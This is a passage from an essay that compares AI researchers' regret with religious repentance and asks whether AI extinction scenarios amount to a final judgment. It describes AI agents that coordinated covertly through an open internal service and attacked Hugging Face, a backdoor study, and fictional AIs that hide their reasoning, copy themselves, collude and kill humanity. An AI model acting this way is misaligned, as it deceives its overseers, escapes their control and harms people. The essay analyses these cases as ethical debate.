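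In about 1998, during a debate about molecular nanotechnology, the proposed engineering of materials atom by atom, Eliezer Yudkowsky first noticed that humanity's survival was at risk. He kept his plan to build AI but changed his reason for it. He recalls in *Raised in Technophilia* that he decided "to run full steam ahead on AI, so as to develop it before nanotechnology". By 2001 he accepted that someone would have to make AI friendly to humans, but he still did not slow down.

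Yudkowsky stopped in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what they would have done. "I knew I had to stop," he writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He had to tell other researchers that he was not ready to write code, and he lost status in a field that valued people with code or funding.

His account comes close to a confession. He refuses to say that he almost destroyed the world, because that would flatter him when his ego deserved a blow. He also takes no comfort in having had no working program, since he had "proposed and intended to build the gun". He plainly feels regret, but he distrusts displays of it and says that a grand emotional drama would have wasted the force of the blow. He admits mostly to bad reasoning, though. He imagines six billion deaths but does not say that he wronged the people he would have put at risk.

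He leaves out repair and anyone who can forgive. After 2002 he worked on how to make AI safe, and a reader could count that as repair, but he does not describe it as something he owed. In 2008 he still hoped to build a general AI once he knew how, so he had given up only his haste. He uses the word "forgive" only to say that Nature, meaning the way things really turn out, "won't forgive you because there were so many excellent justifications for speed".

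### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Hinton told the New York Times on 1 May 2023 that a part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". He was 75 and had just left Google. He wrote on Twitter that he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he said had acted very responsibly.

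This leaves unclear whether Hinton thinks he did something wrong. In October 2024, after winning the Nobel Prize in Physics, he distinguished guilt at doing something you knew you shouldn't do from regret over something that you would do again in the same circumstances but that may turn out badly. He said his regret was the second kind. For Maimonides, repentance is complete when a person meets the same circumstances again and abstains, so Hinton's answer is almost exactly the opposite of this.

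The philosopher Bernard Williams used the term "agent-regret" for something similar. His example is a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel worse than a bystander, and we would think less of him if he didn't, but he has nothing to repent of. Hinton resembles the driver if he could not reasonably have foreseen the danger. But the harm Hinton fears has not happened, so he can still try to prevent it, and he has spent much of his time since 2023 warning about it.

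Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, told the BBC at the end of May 2023 that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop. "You could say I feel lost," he said. He was pleading ignorance as much as admitting fault. Ignorance is a good excuse only for someone who had no reason to know, and Bengio has since written that he had come across the arguments about AI risk earlier but thought human-level AI was decades or more away.

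Yoshua Bengio's actions look more like repair than Hinton's or Yudkowsky's. He moved his research towards safety, chaired an international scientific report on the risks, and in 2025 started LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design AI systems that are safe because they do not pursue goals of their own. This work uses the same skills that helped to create the danger. But neither he nor Hinton asks for forgiveness.

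### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, aged 27. He had worked for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. According to a TIME interview carried by The Bhutanese, many of the best-known researchers to leave with public warnings had worked on safety, whereas Coxon helped build the capabilities he now fears.

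"Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote on X (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). This is a sharper accusation than anything Hinton or Bengio said, but it is directed at the companies. In these statements Coxon does not say that he acted irresponsibly himself, or that he is sorry for the models he trained. He comes closest to admitting fault in a radio interview that WYSO published as *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), where he compares AI companies to characters in *The Lord of the Rings* who take the ring of power in order to destroy it and "end up becoming the bad guys yourselves".

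Stopping is the part of repentance that Stanciuc carries out most fully. He says he is leaving the industry altogether, and he told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up money is good evidence of sincerity. His earlier move from OpenAI to Anthropic changed less. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, explains that he made that move earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere, but concluded that no company could responsibly develop AI beyond human ability without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

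Coxon has so far only planned how to make amends. He told his interviewer that he wants to "get the word out", write concrete scenarios of what could happen, and perhaps work for a regulator or an outside body that checks AI companies. In his posts, which more than 100 million people saw, he warned readers but did not ask for their pardon.

The table scores the four cases on the five parts of repentance, using public statements and conduct.

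| Person | A wrong | Regret | Stopping | Repair | Someone who can forgive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 (told in 2008) | Partly, as bad reasoning | Yes | Yes, until he knew how to build AI safely | Partly, by safety research | No |
| Hinton, 2023 | No | Partly | Yes, he left Google | Partly, by warning | No |
| Bengio, 2023 | Partly | Partly | Partly, by changing his research | Yes, though not as a debt | No |
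| Coxon, 2026 | Partly, by the companies | No | Yes, he left the industry | Planned | No |

Most of the texts ask people to stop, and these four people add some regret and some repair, but the last column is still empty. Nobody has died from the danger they fear, so they may think there is nobody to appease, but they could still apologize to the people put at risk.

### "Someone else would have built it"

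Hinton's excuse is that his work made no difference, because others would have done the same. AI companies give a similar excuse, but they say that their work makes things better, because others would do it less safely.

Hinton's version needs three premises. The first, that somebody else would have developed neural networks, is probably true. Bengio, LeCun and others were working on similar methods, and fast graphics chips and large datasets were becoming widely available.

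The second premise, that they would have done it about as soon, is harder to defend. If the field had taken five years longer, the people working on safety would have had five more years. The excuse covers only the harm that would have come just as soon anyway.

The third excuse is that a person who makes no difference does no wrong. Suppose ten men shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and any one bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the prisoner would have died anyway, so if this were a good excuse, nobody would be guilty of the killing. Even if the excuse reduces the blame, it does not remove the duty to repair the harm. A thief still has to return an unlocked bicycle that someone else would have stolen by evening.

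The companies' version needs more premises:

1. A rival will build superintelligence if we stop.
2. Ours would be less dangerous than the rival's.
3. If we get there first, we can prevent the harm the rival would have done.
4. Our taking part does not make everyone's systems more dangerous.
5. No better course is open to us.

Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind in 2010, gave an early statement of the first premise in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 post. He wrote that making AI friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful general AI, so a group that insisted on friendliness first would be unlikely to win. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, answered that outpacing rivals has no value unless you can offer a better outcome than they would, which is the second premise. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company would do better than its rivals, and each company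 is tempted to believe that it would, though they can't all be the safest.

An invented example shows how much depends on the fourth premise. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if our company wins the race and 20 per cent otherwise, and we have a one in three chance of winning. If we join, the overall chance falls to about 18.3 per cent. But if one more competitor makes every company hurry, adding two percentage points to the risk whoever wins, it rises to about 20.3 per cent. Joining would then slightly increase the risk, even though we really were the safest company. There is some reason to worry about this, because Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over doubts about its approach to safety, and the result was another leading competitor.

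Carl Shulman, a researcher who also commented on the 2008 post, thought the reasoning was not wrong in itself, but that people go wrong by applying it in a biased way. Yudkowsky objected to the comparison with rivals altogether. He wrote that even the best available project could kill everyone, because being better than its rivals would not make it safe. He suspected that AI researchers imagined another group beating them more vividly than they imagined making a fatal mistake themselves.

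The fifth premise has the most practical importance. Coxon attacks it in the thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* presents in Turkish. He thinks that anyone who accepts the race must be extraordinarily confident that no better path exists. He sees a better path in agreements between American companies on the pace of AI development, which he believes recent incidents have made more feasible. He is less hopeful about preventing a global race. Fortune (2026) quotes him asking researchers who carry on with their work because "it's happening anyway" whether they might use the moment to "call for different conditions". Amodei's proposals and the support he got from rival chief executives make this premise weaker than it was in 2008, but President Trump's refusal shows that it is not simply false.

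### Those who stay

Many employees agree with Coxon about the danger but have not resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to him the next day: "Jacob is correct here; we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* gives his estimate as under 10 per cent, but the post itself, which Stanciuc quotes, gives the higher figure. According to KSL, Hubinger soon added that Anthropic's own risk report rates present systems as unlikely to gain that kind of power. His colleague Samuel Marks agrees that AI developers seriously believe extinction is possible, according to Euro.cz's *AI si zahrává s našimi životy, bez regulace může vyhubit lidstvo*.

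Those who stay argue that safety research needs access to advanced models. In 2023 Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described Hubinger's plan to train Anthropic's model, Claude, with a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and then see whether standard training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, warned him that it might, because crude deception is inefficient. In 2024 *Sleeper Agents*, a study of related models by Hubinger and his colleagues, found that standard safety training often failed to remove the hidden behaviour. This useful finding would have been hard to reach without a capable model to experiment on, but it doesn't show that the company also has to race to build the next one.

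Coxon told WYSO that the people who stay are "potentially" right and that leaving might be a mistake. His own departure removed someone who made models more capable, whereas a safety researcher who leaves may only make the work less safe. One example is Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic earlier and, according to Futurism, hoped to study poetry and practise "courageous speech". His resignation did nothing obvious to reduce the danger.

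Williams invented a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more zealous man will take it. Counting consequences favours accepting, but Williams thought it leaves out the fact that George would be acting against everything he cares about. Coxon similarly describes his own choice as one between trying to help and saying "I want no part in this".

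Staying is hard to describe as repentance, because at most it offers repair without stopping, like Maimonides' man who enters the ritual bath still holding the lizard. Hubinger would presumably answer that he has nothing to give up, since his own work makes the models safer and does not cause the danger. That answer is stronger if the company would stop when its safety researchers told it to. The Straits Times reports in *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) that Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development if it fails to control the risks, though Amodei says it would still stop if safety proved impossible.

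### Hunger strikes, hearings and attacks

Outsiders have also tried to hold AI developers to account. In September 2025, according to The Verge, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began one outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi stopped after about a week, Sheremet after a little over two, and Reichstadter after about a month. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other major companies did the same. Reichstadter went further, calling on Anthropic's managers and staff to stop what he considered reckless conduct and to remedy the harm it had already done.

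Reichstadter names a wrong and asks for both stopping and repair, so his demand is closer to a call to repent than any of the six texts that call for a halt. A hunger strike also suits a moral appeal, since the striker cannot compel the person inside the building and can only shame them, but it doesn't show that the accusation is true. Neither company agreed to the strikers' demands.

Public bodies can demand answers with more authority. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Axios reported. On 5 October the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk, where witnesses from the laboratories and recently departed employees spoke. An inquiry can require an organisation to produce records and name who decided what, which people never have to do when they examine their own consciences.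 Legislators can also compel companies to repair harm by making them liable for it. None of this depends on remorse, so an executive who gives accurate evidence without feeling any has still answered for his conduct.

In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco at night. Altman wrote that it bounced off the house and hurt nobody. Federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas and alleged that he was carrying a document about the danger of human extinction from AI. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, condemned the attack. An attack like this is not a moral reckoning in any useful sense, though some people may see it as retribution, because the target gets no chance to answer an accusation and nobody weighs the evidence. It could not have stopped AI development either, because OpenAI's models do not depend on Altman being alive.

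### The fallen angels and the Hugging Face incident

The dispute about blame changed after the Hugging Face incident, because the AI systems themselves seemed to be the culprits. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on hacking tasks and intended each to work alone. According to an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, roughly 1,200 agents found an internal service they could use as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face's servers.

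Alexei Grinbaum, a philosopher at the French research centre CEA-Saclay, analyses the episode in *The Hermon Moment* (2026). The agents developed conventions, such as markers for telling others to hold or stop, and took on roles as owners, recruiters and coordinators. Some risked ending their own runs to get information useful to others. One agent, which had promised to do this and then tried to delay, wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." Grinbaum calls the resulting order "the Board". No agent founded it and none ruled it alone, but later agents treated its rules as reasons for action. He does not call it a person or assign it moral responsibility, because it has no stable membership and no procedure for holding it to account.

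He compares it with the story of the Watchers in 1 Enoch, a Jewish work from the last centuries BCE. The Watchers are heavenly beings who want human wives. Their leader, Shemihazah, fears that the others will back out and that "I alone shall have to pay the penalty of a great sin". So two hundred of them swear an oath on Mount Hermon to go through with it together. The oath binds them to the plan and shares the liability among them, though the later judgment still distinguishes what individual Watchers did.

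OpenAI's logs contain no such oath. The agents' order grew through thousands of small acts, such as copying a naming convention or accepting a task. Grinbaum argues that people cannot follow 70,000 messages, so they retell the events as a story with a beginning and a main character. He calls the invented beginning a "Hermon moment". Within days, journalists were writing about a swarm, a hive mind and a "rogue AI collective". The investigators found that PHASEONE[big], the agent readers would most naturally cast as Shemihazah because it handed out many tasks, was not the main coordinator of the attack.

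Grinbaum warns that once the collective has become the villain, the responsibility of the people who "designed, deployed and supervised" the systems "receives less scrutiny". In the myth the Watchers choose to descend, but at OpenAI people chose to run the agents, designed the test and left open a service through which the agents could communicate. The comparison with angels therefore leaves out the people who could most easily have prevented the attack, which supports his warning.

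He cites press reports as evidence that the story took shape, but he does not measure whether OpenAI received less scrutiny because of it. Hawley's inquiry was into the company. A speaker can also blame the agents and the companies at once. Coxon told WYSO that the agents acted "basically of their own accord" and had "just decided" that hacking would be useful, but he used this to accuse the companies of racing ahead with something they could not control. Blaming the agents is more likely to protect developers when the speaker isn't already critical of them.

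Later in 1 Enoch, the Watchers ask Enoch to write a petition for forgiveness on their behalf, and God rejects it. The story therefore has a request for pardon and someone able to grant it, both missing from every case in the table above. Grinbaum focuses instead on the Watchers' victims, who had no say in the oath and ask the angels to take their case to God. He concludes that developers must account for their choices to the people their work makes vulnerable, however sincere their intentions. Because developers cannot fully control the consequences, luck will affect how the public judges them, as it does Williams' lorry driver. He would also require anyone who proposes another experiment of this kind to first explain to the people it could affect what now justifies running it.

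## Whether extinction scenarios contain a final judgment

In 1 Enoch, God rejects the Watchers' petition and orders an archangel to bind them under the earth until the day of judgment, which gives their victims the justice they had asked for. Critics who see a last judgment in warnings of AI extinction imply that those warnings describe something similar. A final judgment needs a judge, a moral standard, a record of deeds and different fates for different people, and a reader can look for each of these in the extinction scenarios.

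### The claim of indifference

The AI in these scenarios usually has no opinion of the people it kills. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI does not hate you or love you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something ...", a sentence other writers still repeat. He had in mind an AI that could build things molecule by molecule, and so rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. Such an AI wouldn't need armies or blackmail. People would die unless it considered the effects on them when choosing its plan.

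The judge in Revelation has to consider each person in order to condemn him, whereas the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario kills people because it disregards them.

In 2016 Yudkowsky broke the claim into parts and asked the economist Bryan Caplan, who did not share his fears, which of them he denied. One part was that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a clever AI is not automatically kind. Another was that an AI could hurt you without hating you. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would end up with fewer if it left you alive, because it could have made some from you. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the first part too full of jargon to be sure about.

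In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares responds to the objection that an indifferent AI might leave people alone, as most of us leave most insects alone. He argues that the AI doesn't have to want your body, because taking the sun's energy would kill you just as well. He says it can take both the sun and the living things on Earth, as long as living things yield more energy than it takes to collect them. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs care nothing for us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

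The weak point is the assumption that the AI doesn't care about us at all. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Chapter 5*, on their book's website, that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has replied that keeping humans alive would take such a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources that very slight concern might be enough. If he is right, some or all of us might live, but because of a preference the AI happened to have, not because of anything we had done. His objection is therefore relevant to whether everyone dies, but hardly relevant to whether anyone is judging us.

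An indifferent AI could also kill on purpose, just as a man can poison a wasps' nest above his front door without finding the wasps guilty of anything. Mowshowitz, in his *Book Review* of the 2025 book, warns against making too much of whether the AI "tries to kill us", since he thinks its intent is largely irrelevant. He is right if the aim is to predict deaths, but the AI's reason for killing matters for a comparison with judgment, because only some reasons amount to a verdict.

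### Sable and the plague

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their argument in the 2025 book with a story about an AI called Sable, which SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells. Sable's makers run it overnight on 200,000 chips to solve mathematical problems. It works out how to hide its reasoning, gets the company to unknowingly train its plans into later versions, and steals a copy of itself. Once a version reaches the public, Sable can build a file on every person on Earth and decide how to manipulate them.

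Sable still needs people to keep its data centres running, so it can't kill them all. Instead it designs a virus that gives its victims a mild cold and, about a month later, twelve kinds of cancer. Each patient needs a personal cure, which the public version of Sable can propose after analysing the patient's genome for an hour, so Sable can choose whom to save. Six months after the outbreak a tenth of humanity is dead, and robots soon begin to replace the workers who die. About three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable makes itself superintelligent and no longer needs anyone.

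Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would probably then kill the survivors directly, but they allow that side effects might kill them instead. Its waste heat might boil the oceans, as the blogger Scott Alexander relates in *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten, or its solar panels might cover the farmland or block the sun. Alexander finds the plot needlessly dramatic. Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending as a prediction and the rest as one way it could happen.

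The middle of this story looks more like a judgment than the end does. During the plague, a powerful being has a file on everybody, examines patients one at a time and decides who will live. But its files cover how to influence people, not what they have done, and it saves those who are useful to it. A cruel engineer who could keep a power station running would have a better chance of being saved than a kind poet, but would live only a few more years.

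AI researchers die in larger numbers than other people early in the plague because, according to SuperSummary, many of them were at a conference in San Francisco while the virus was spreading there. A reader might take their deaths for poetic justice, but a conference like that also attracts people who work on making AI safe.

By the end, Sable treats humans more the way people treat orangutans. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains this analogy from the book. Few people who clear forests wish orangutans harm. The orangutans lose their home because people want the land, and their behavior makes no difference.

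### The race ending of AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, has two endings, and everybody dies in the one called "race". A fictional American company, OpenBrain, discovers signs that its AI, Agent-4, is working against it. The company's safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 until they understand what is happening. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times, causing a public outcry. But a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

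Agent-4 secretly designs a successor that is loyal to itself, and people come to trust the successor with the economy and the army. By 2028 people mock those who had warned about AI. The American and Chinese AIs make a deal without their governments' knowledge, and a joint successor covers more and more of the planet with factories. In mid-2030 it decides that the remaining humans are too much of an obstacle. It quietly spreads biological weapons through the major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the few who were in bunkers or submarines.

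AI 2027 likens Agent-4's concern for what humans want to most people's concern for what insects want. The six committee members who voted to continue die in the same way as the four who voted to stop. So do the whistleblower, the safety team, the investors who had become trillionaires, the Chinese leader who had offered large concessions in return for a pause, and people who have never used a computer.

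In an interview included in LeadingAge Ohio's *Some believe computers will terminate all of us*, a journalist asked Yudkowsky and Soares whether they personally expected superintelligence to kill them, and they answered "yeah" and "yup". By contrast, biblical figures who know in advance that a city or a world will perish, such as Noah and Lot, usually escape.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes the race ending as the scenario in which everyone dies because the United States cares too much about beating China to value humanity's safety. That is a fair reading, and it means that wrongdoing helps to cause the deaths. But the deaths are still not a judgment on the people who die, just as passengers who drown because their captain raced a rival through fog have not been judged.

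In the race ending, robots scan the brains of the dead and store copies "for future study or revival". These copies could serve as a record of deeds. A complete scan would presumably preserve a person's memories, including memories of every wrong they had done, so it would contain more than the scrolls in Revelation. But nobody in the scenario uses the scans to judge the dead.

Extinction fits one part of the definition well, since it would be an end-time event. It would be even more final than the events in most scriptures, where the righteous go on living. Maimonides' yearly judgment isn't final, while extinction by an indifferent AI would be final but not a judgment.

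### One fate for everyone

Religious writers also had to make sense of disasters that killed many people, and they did not always see the disasters as judgments.

Noah's flood in Genesis is clearly a judgment. God sees that the earth is full of violence and decides to destroy all flesh, but he calls Noah righteous, and Noah survives with his wife, his three sons and their wives. The flood separates the righteous from the wicked only roughly. God describes only Noah as righteous and saves the others as his household, while infants and animals drown. In the Talmud, the rabbis ask what the animals had done, and Joshua ben Korha answers with a parable about a man who puts up a wedding canopy for his son and tears it down when the son dies, because it was only for him. Animals likewise existed for the sake of people, so they had no purpose once people were condemned. On this reading, the animals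 are much like humanity in the race ending, since they die because of a plan that is not about them. The flood is not a final judgment, since God promises never to repeat it.

At Sodom, God investigates the outcry against the city, but there is no written record. The sorting of people is again rough, since Lot's family leave with him. His wife then dies on the road because she looks back.

Ecclesiastes 9 is much closer to the AI scenarios. Its author calls it an evil that the same fate awaits the righteous and the wicked, those who offer sacrifices and those who don't. He compares people to fish caught in a net, because their time comes on them suddenly. He means ordinary death, which takes people separately, whereas extinction would take them together. But the book ends by promising that God will bring every deed into judgment. Many scholars think a later editor added that ending. If they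 are right, someone in antiquity already found a single fate for everyone too bleak a way to end the book.

The most famous argument of this kind in modern Europe concerned the Lisbon earthquake, which struck on All Saints' Day, 1 November 1755, when the churches were full. The earthquake and the tsunami and fires that followed killed tens of thousands of people. The next year Gabriel Malagrida, a Jesuit preacher, published a pamphlet that blamed the disaster on Lisbon's sins, including its theatres, dances and bullfights. He thought it scandalous to call the earthquake natural, because people would then see no need to repent. The king's chief minister, who was trying to rebuild the city, banished him.

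Malagrida's account has a judge and a standard, but the deaths do not fit the standard. In his poem on the disaster, Voltaire asked what crime the infants crushed at their mothers' breasts had committed, and whether Lisbon had more vices than London or Paris, where people were still dancing. Luke's gospel contains a similar objection. Jesus mentions eighteen people who died when a tower fell at Siloam, and denies that they were worse than anyone else in Jerusalem. He then uses the accident to warn his listeners to repent or perish, without treating it as a verdict on the dead.

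Voltaire was also attacking philosophers who held that all is for the best. Rousseau replied in a letter of August 1756, defending providence. He wrote that nature had not built twenty thousand houses of six or seven storeys in Lisbon, and that far fewer people would have died if they had lived further apart and in lighter buildings. He added that some died because they went back for their clothes, papers or money.

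| Case | Judge | Moral standard | Record of deeds | Different fates by desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noah's flood | God | Yes, against violence | No; God sees for himself | Yes, roughly |
| Sodom | God | Yes, against wickedness | Partly, an outcry that God checks | Yes, roughly |
| Ecclesiastes 9 | God, who gives no verdict here | Yes, but it changes nothing | No | No |
| Lisbon, according to Malagrida | God | Yes, against the city's sins | No | No |
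| Lisbon, according to Voltaire | No verdict | No | No | No |
| The 2025 book's story | No | No; usefulness, for a time | No; files for manipulating people | No |
| Race ending of AI 2027 | No | No | No; brain scans that nobody reads for deeds | No |

Of the writers on Lisbon, Rousseau is closest to those who warn about AI. He attributes the deaths to human choices that could have gone differently, and he doesn't claim that the dead deserved to die. His argument leads to a moral reckoning that living people can hold, about who built the houses and who allowed it. The comparison is imperfect because many in Lisbon had at least chosen to live in tall houses, whereas most of those who would die in the race ending have no say in what OpenBrain does.

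### Thelot's six stages

Ruby Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, argues that stories about AI have the structure of religious prophecy, including its judgment. She divides millenarianism, the belief that a period of upheaval will bring in a perfect age, into six stages.

| Stage | In millenarian belief | In stories about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | People despair of the world as it is | Human bodies and minds are flawed |
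| Prophecy | Someone foretells a cataclysm and calls on people to prepare | AI will free us from our mortal bodies |
| Tribulation | War, famine or collapse, which usually leaves only the worthy | People lose their jobs and AI upends society |
| Existential risk | The survival of humanity is at stake | A misaligned superintelligence could end humanity |
| Intervention | A divine figure saves or judges the world | A researcher solves the alignment problem |
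| Utopia | A perfect age rewards the believers | Abundance, life on other planets, minds living in computers |

She finds the likeness to Christian belief especially strong because the superintelligence, like the Antichrist, deceives people by seeming good, and because humanity's salvation depends on whether a few technologists can align it in time. She calls eschatology, the doctrine of last things, "a sorting mechanism", and thinks the AI version also sorts people.

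She then asks who will be saved. The people she treats as the main visionaries of AI, including Altman, Musk and Kurzweil, offer escapes such as uploading one's mind or leaving the planet, but she expects only an elite to be able to afford them. She worries about everybody else, pointing to facial recognition that misidentifies black and brown faces and hiring software that excludes disabled applicants. If such systems are the first steps towards superintelligence, she argues, we can guess that its makers will treat the lives of people in these groups as expendable.

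This is a serious worry, but it is about the sixth stage, where some people can enter the utopia and others can't. The warnings of extinction stop at the fourth stage, where, as Thelot describes it, the superintelligence destroys us all. The rich would die along with the applicants whom the hiring software had rejected. Thelot is also wrong that the cataclysm is inevitable in both kinds of story and necessary for paradise to arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares campaign to prevent it, and they think nothing good for us would follow it.

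Thelot could answer that the fear and the hope belong together, since the same people often hold both. Yudkowsky and Soares write on their book's website that humanity should build superintelligence someday, once it understands much more. A medieval painter put heaven and hell on the same church wall, and a critic who looked only at the damned would miss the point of the picture. Extinction and utopia would likewise be two halves of one story, whose readers are told which half to choose.

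In the painting, a judge can send two neighbours in opposite directions, but in the AI story they share the same fate, whether that is extinction or whatever follows a success. Because either outcome would apply to everyone, a person can't secure the better one by his own good conduct.

Even in the utopia, the sorting Thelot describes isn't moral. Her gated city admits people who can pay or have the right connections, and she objects to it for that reason. A small group with the power to decide who benefits would be closer to a judge. In the other ending of AI 2027, in which OpenBrain slows down, the superintelligence obeys such a group, a committee of company leaders and officials who hold power over the fate of humanity. They mostly use it well, but AI 2027 warns that a group in that position could seize total power. Such a committee could reward its friends and punish its enemies. Whether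 that counted as a judgment would depend on whether the committee cared what people deserved.

### Judging a species as a whole

Perhaps a final judgment does not require different people to meet different fates. Biblical prophets often judge whole peoples. Amos condemns Damascus, Gaza and Tyre without asking which of their inhabitants were innocent. A court can also try a defendant who stands alone. On this view, humanity would be the defendant, and extinction would be its sentence for racing ahead with AI after many warnings and for treating weaker species much as the AI would treat us.

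Judgment in general does not require different fates for individuals, since a trial can have a single defendant, though different fates are part of a final judgment as most people picture it. Judgment does require that a verdict of innocence be possible and that the defendant's conduct decide the verdict. Nineveh was judged as a whole in this sense, since God spared the city when its people turned from evil and would otherwise have destroyed it.

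Humanity's survival in the AI scenarios would not depend on its goodness in the same way. A generous and peaceful civilisation that built a superintelligence to cure its sick would die if it made an honest mistake in training it, while a tyranny that banned the technology because the tyrant feared losing his throne would survive. Conduct matters somewhat because greed and haste make mistakes more likely, and Buterin's reading reflects this. But the AI doesn't kill people for being greedy or hasty, and the same mistake would be just as deadly if a tired engineer made it.

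It is also doubtful that humanity can be judged as a group. The committee in the race ending can bear collective blame because it has members, a procedure and a vote, but the world's eight billion people have no such organization. Ezekiel objected to punishing people for what others did, writing that a son shall not suffer for the guilt of his father. Anyone who believes in collective judgment has to explain why a baby born the day before the spraying should be judged with everyone else. The prophets could reply that Israel had made a covenant with God on behalf of its descendants, but nobody has made one on behalf of the species.

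### Judgment as revelation

Another reply is that judgment can expose people without a judge sentencing them. In John's gospel, the judgment is that light came into the world and people preferred darkness. The Greek word, *krisis*, can mean a separation or a decision as well as a verdict. On this view, people judge themselves by how they respond, and a catastrophe reveals what they were all along. The race ending can be read this way. As the danger approaches, six members of the committee are willing to gamble with everyone's lives to keep a lead, four are not, and one employee is willing to risk a career to tell the public.

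This gives people different moral records, which the other reply did not. But a disaster that exposes everyone's character is not much of a revelation if nobody sees what it exposes. In the race ending, the public believes until the spraying that the alignment problem has been solved. Most people are dead within hours, and they never learn what the committee did.

Any exposure has to come before the extinction, while people are alive to see it. In *AI 2027*, the leaked memo leads to angry legislators, subpoenas and a new oversight committee, so OpenBrain faces a moral reckoning and survives it. The reader also witnesses these events and can't help forming a view of the committee. In that limited sense, the scenario invites a judgment, as a tragedy does when it leaves the audience to decide who was to blame. The reader is still alive and can act on that judgment by opposing a vote like the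 committee's.

Christians and Muslims can also believe, without contradiction, that AI will kill everyone and that God will then judge the dead. In Revelation the sea gives up its dead for judgment, and God could presumably judge people killed by a machine too. But this judgment comes from the believer's faith and is not part of the AI scenario, since it would come just as surely if everyone died in a natural plague.

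### What is lost without sorting, and partial survival

Apocalyptic writers badly wanted a final judgment. In Revelation, the souls of the martyrs ask God how long he will wait before he avenges their blood, and Daniel promises that the wise will shine like stars. Extinction by an indifferent AI brings no such judgment. The researchers who were mocked in 2028 turn out to be right, but nobody is left to admit it. The victims get no redress, and the committee members who gambled with their lives suffer the same fate as children who had no part in the decision.

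The absence of a verdict also has some advantages. Voltaire's question about the infants is devastating for Malagrida, who had said that God was punishing the city, but not for Yudkowsky, who never says that the victims have earned their deaths. Yudkowsky also can't promise safety to those who believe him, as leaders of doomsday sects have often done. If the warning about AI is right, a person who accepts it faces the same death as a neighbour who laughed at it, unless the two of them help to get development stopped.

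If some people survived, their fate would again differ from everyone else's. In the 2025 book, the survivors are the workers Sable needs, and they live for only a few more years. In the race ending, the last to die are people in bunkers and crews on submarines, whom distance protects for a while. Buterin doubts that biological weapons would work as cleanly as they do in the scenario. If they failed somewhere, the survivors might be islanders, sailors, and people rich enough to have built a shelter, some of whom would have made their money from AI. None of these groups would survive because of its merits, and an AI developer in a bunker would have a better chance than someone in a city flat who had objected to AI.

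If the AI revived some of the dead from their stored brain scans, it would presumably do so to study them, without calling them to account. In the race ending, it also breeds human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything it does. AI 2027 says they are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They are alive because they please the AI, which is a kind of selection, but one in which integrity would be a disadvantage.

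If some people survived, a more modest reckoning among humans would be possible. One person in a thousand would be about eight million people, more than enough for courts, newspapers and historians. They could read the committee's minutes, record who had voted to stop, say publicly that the people who were laughed at had been right, and try any of the six who had reached a bunker.

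## Arguments and stories in which machines judge humanity

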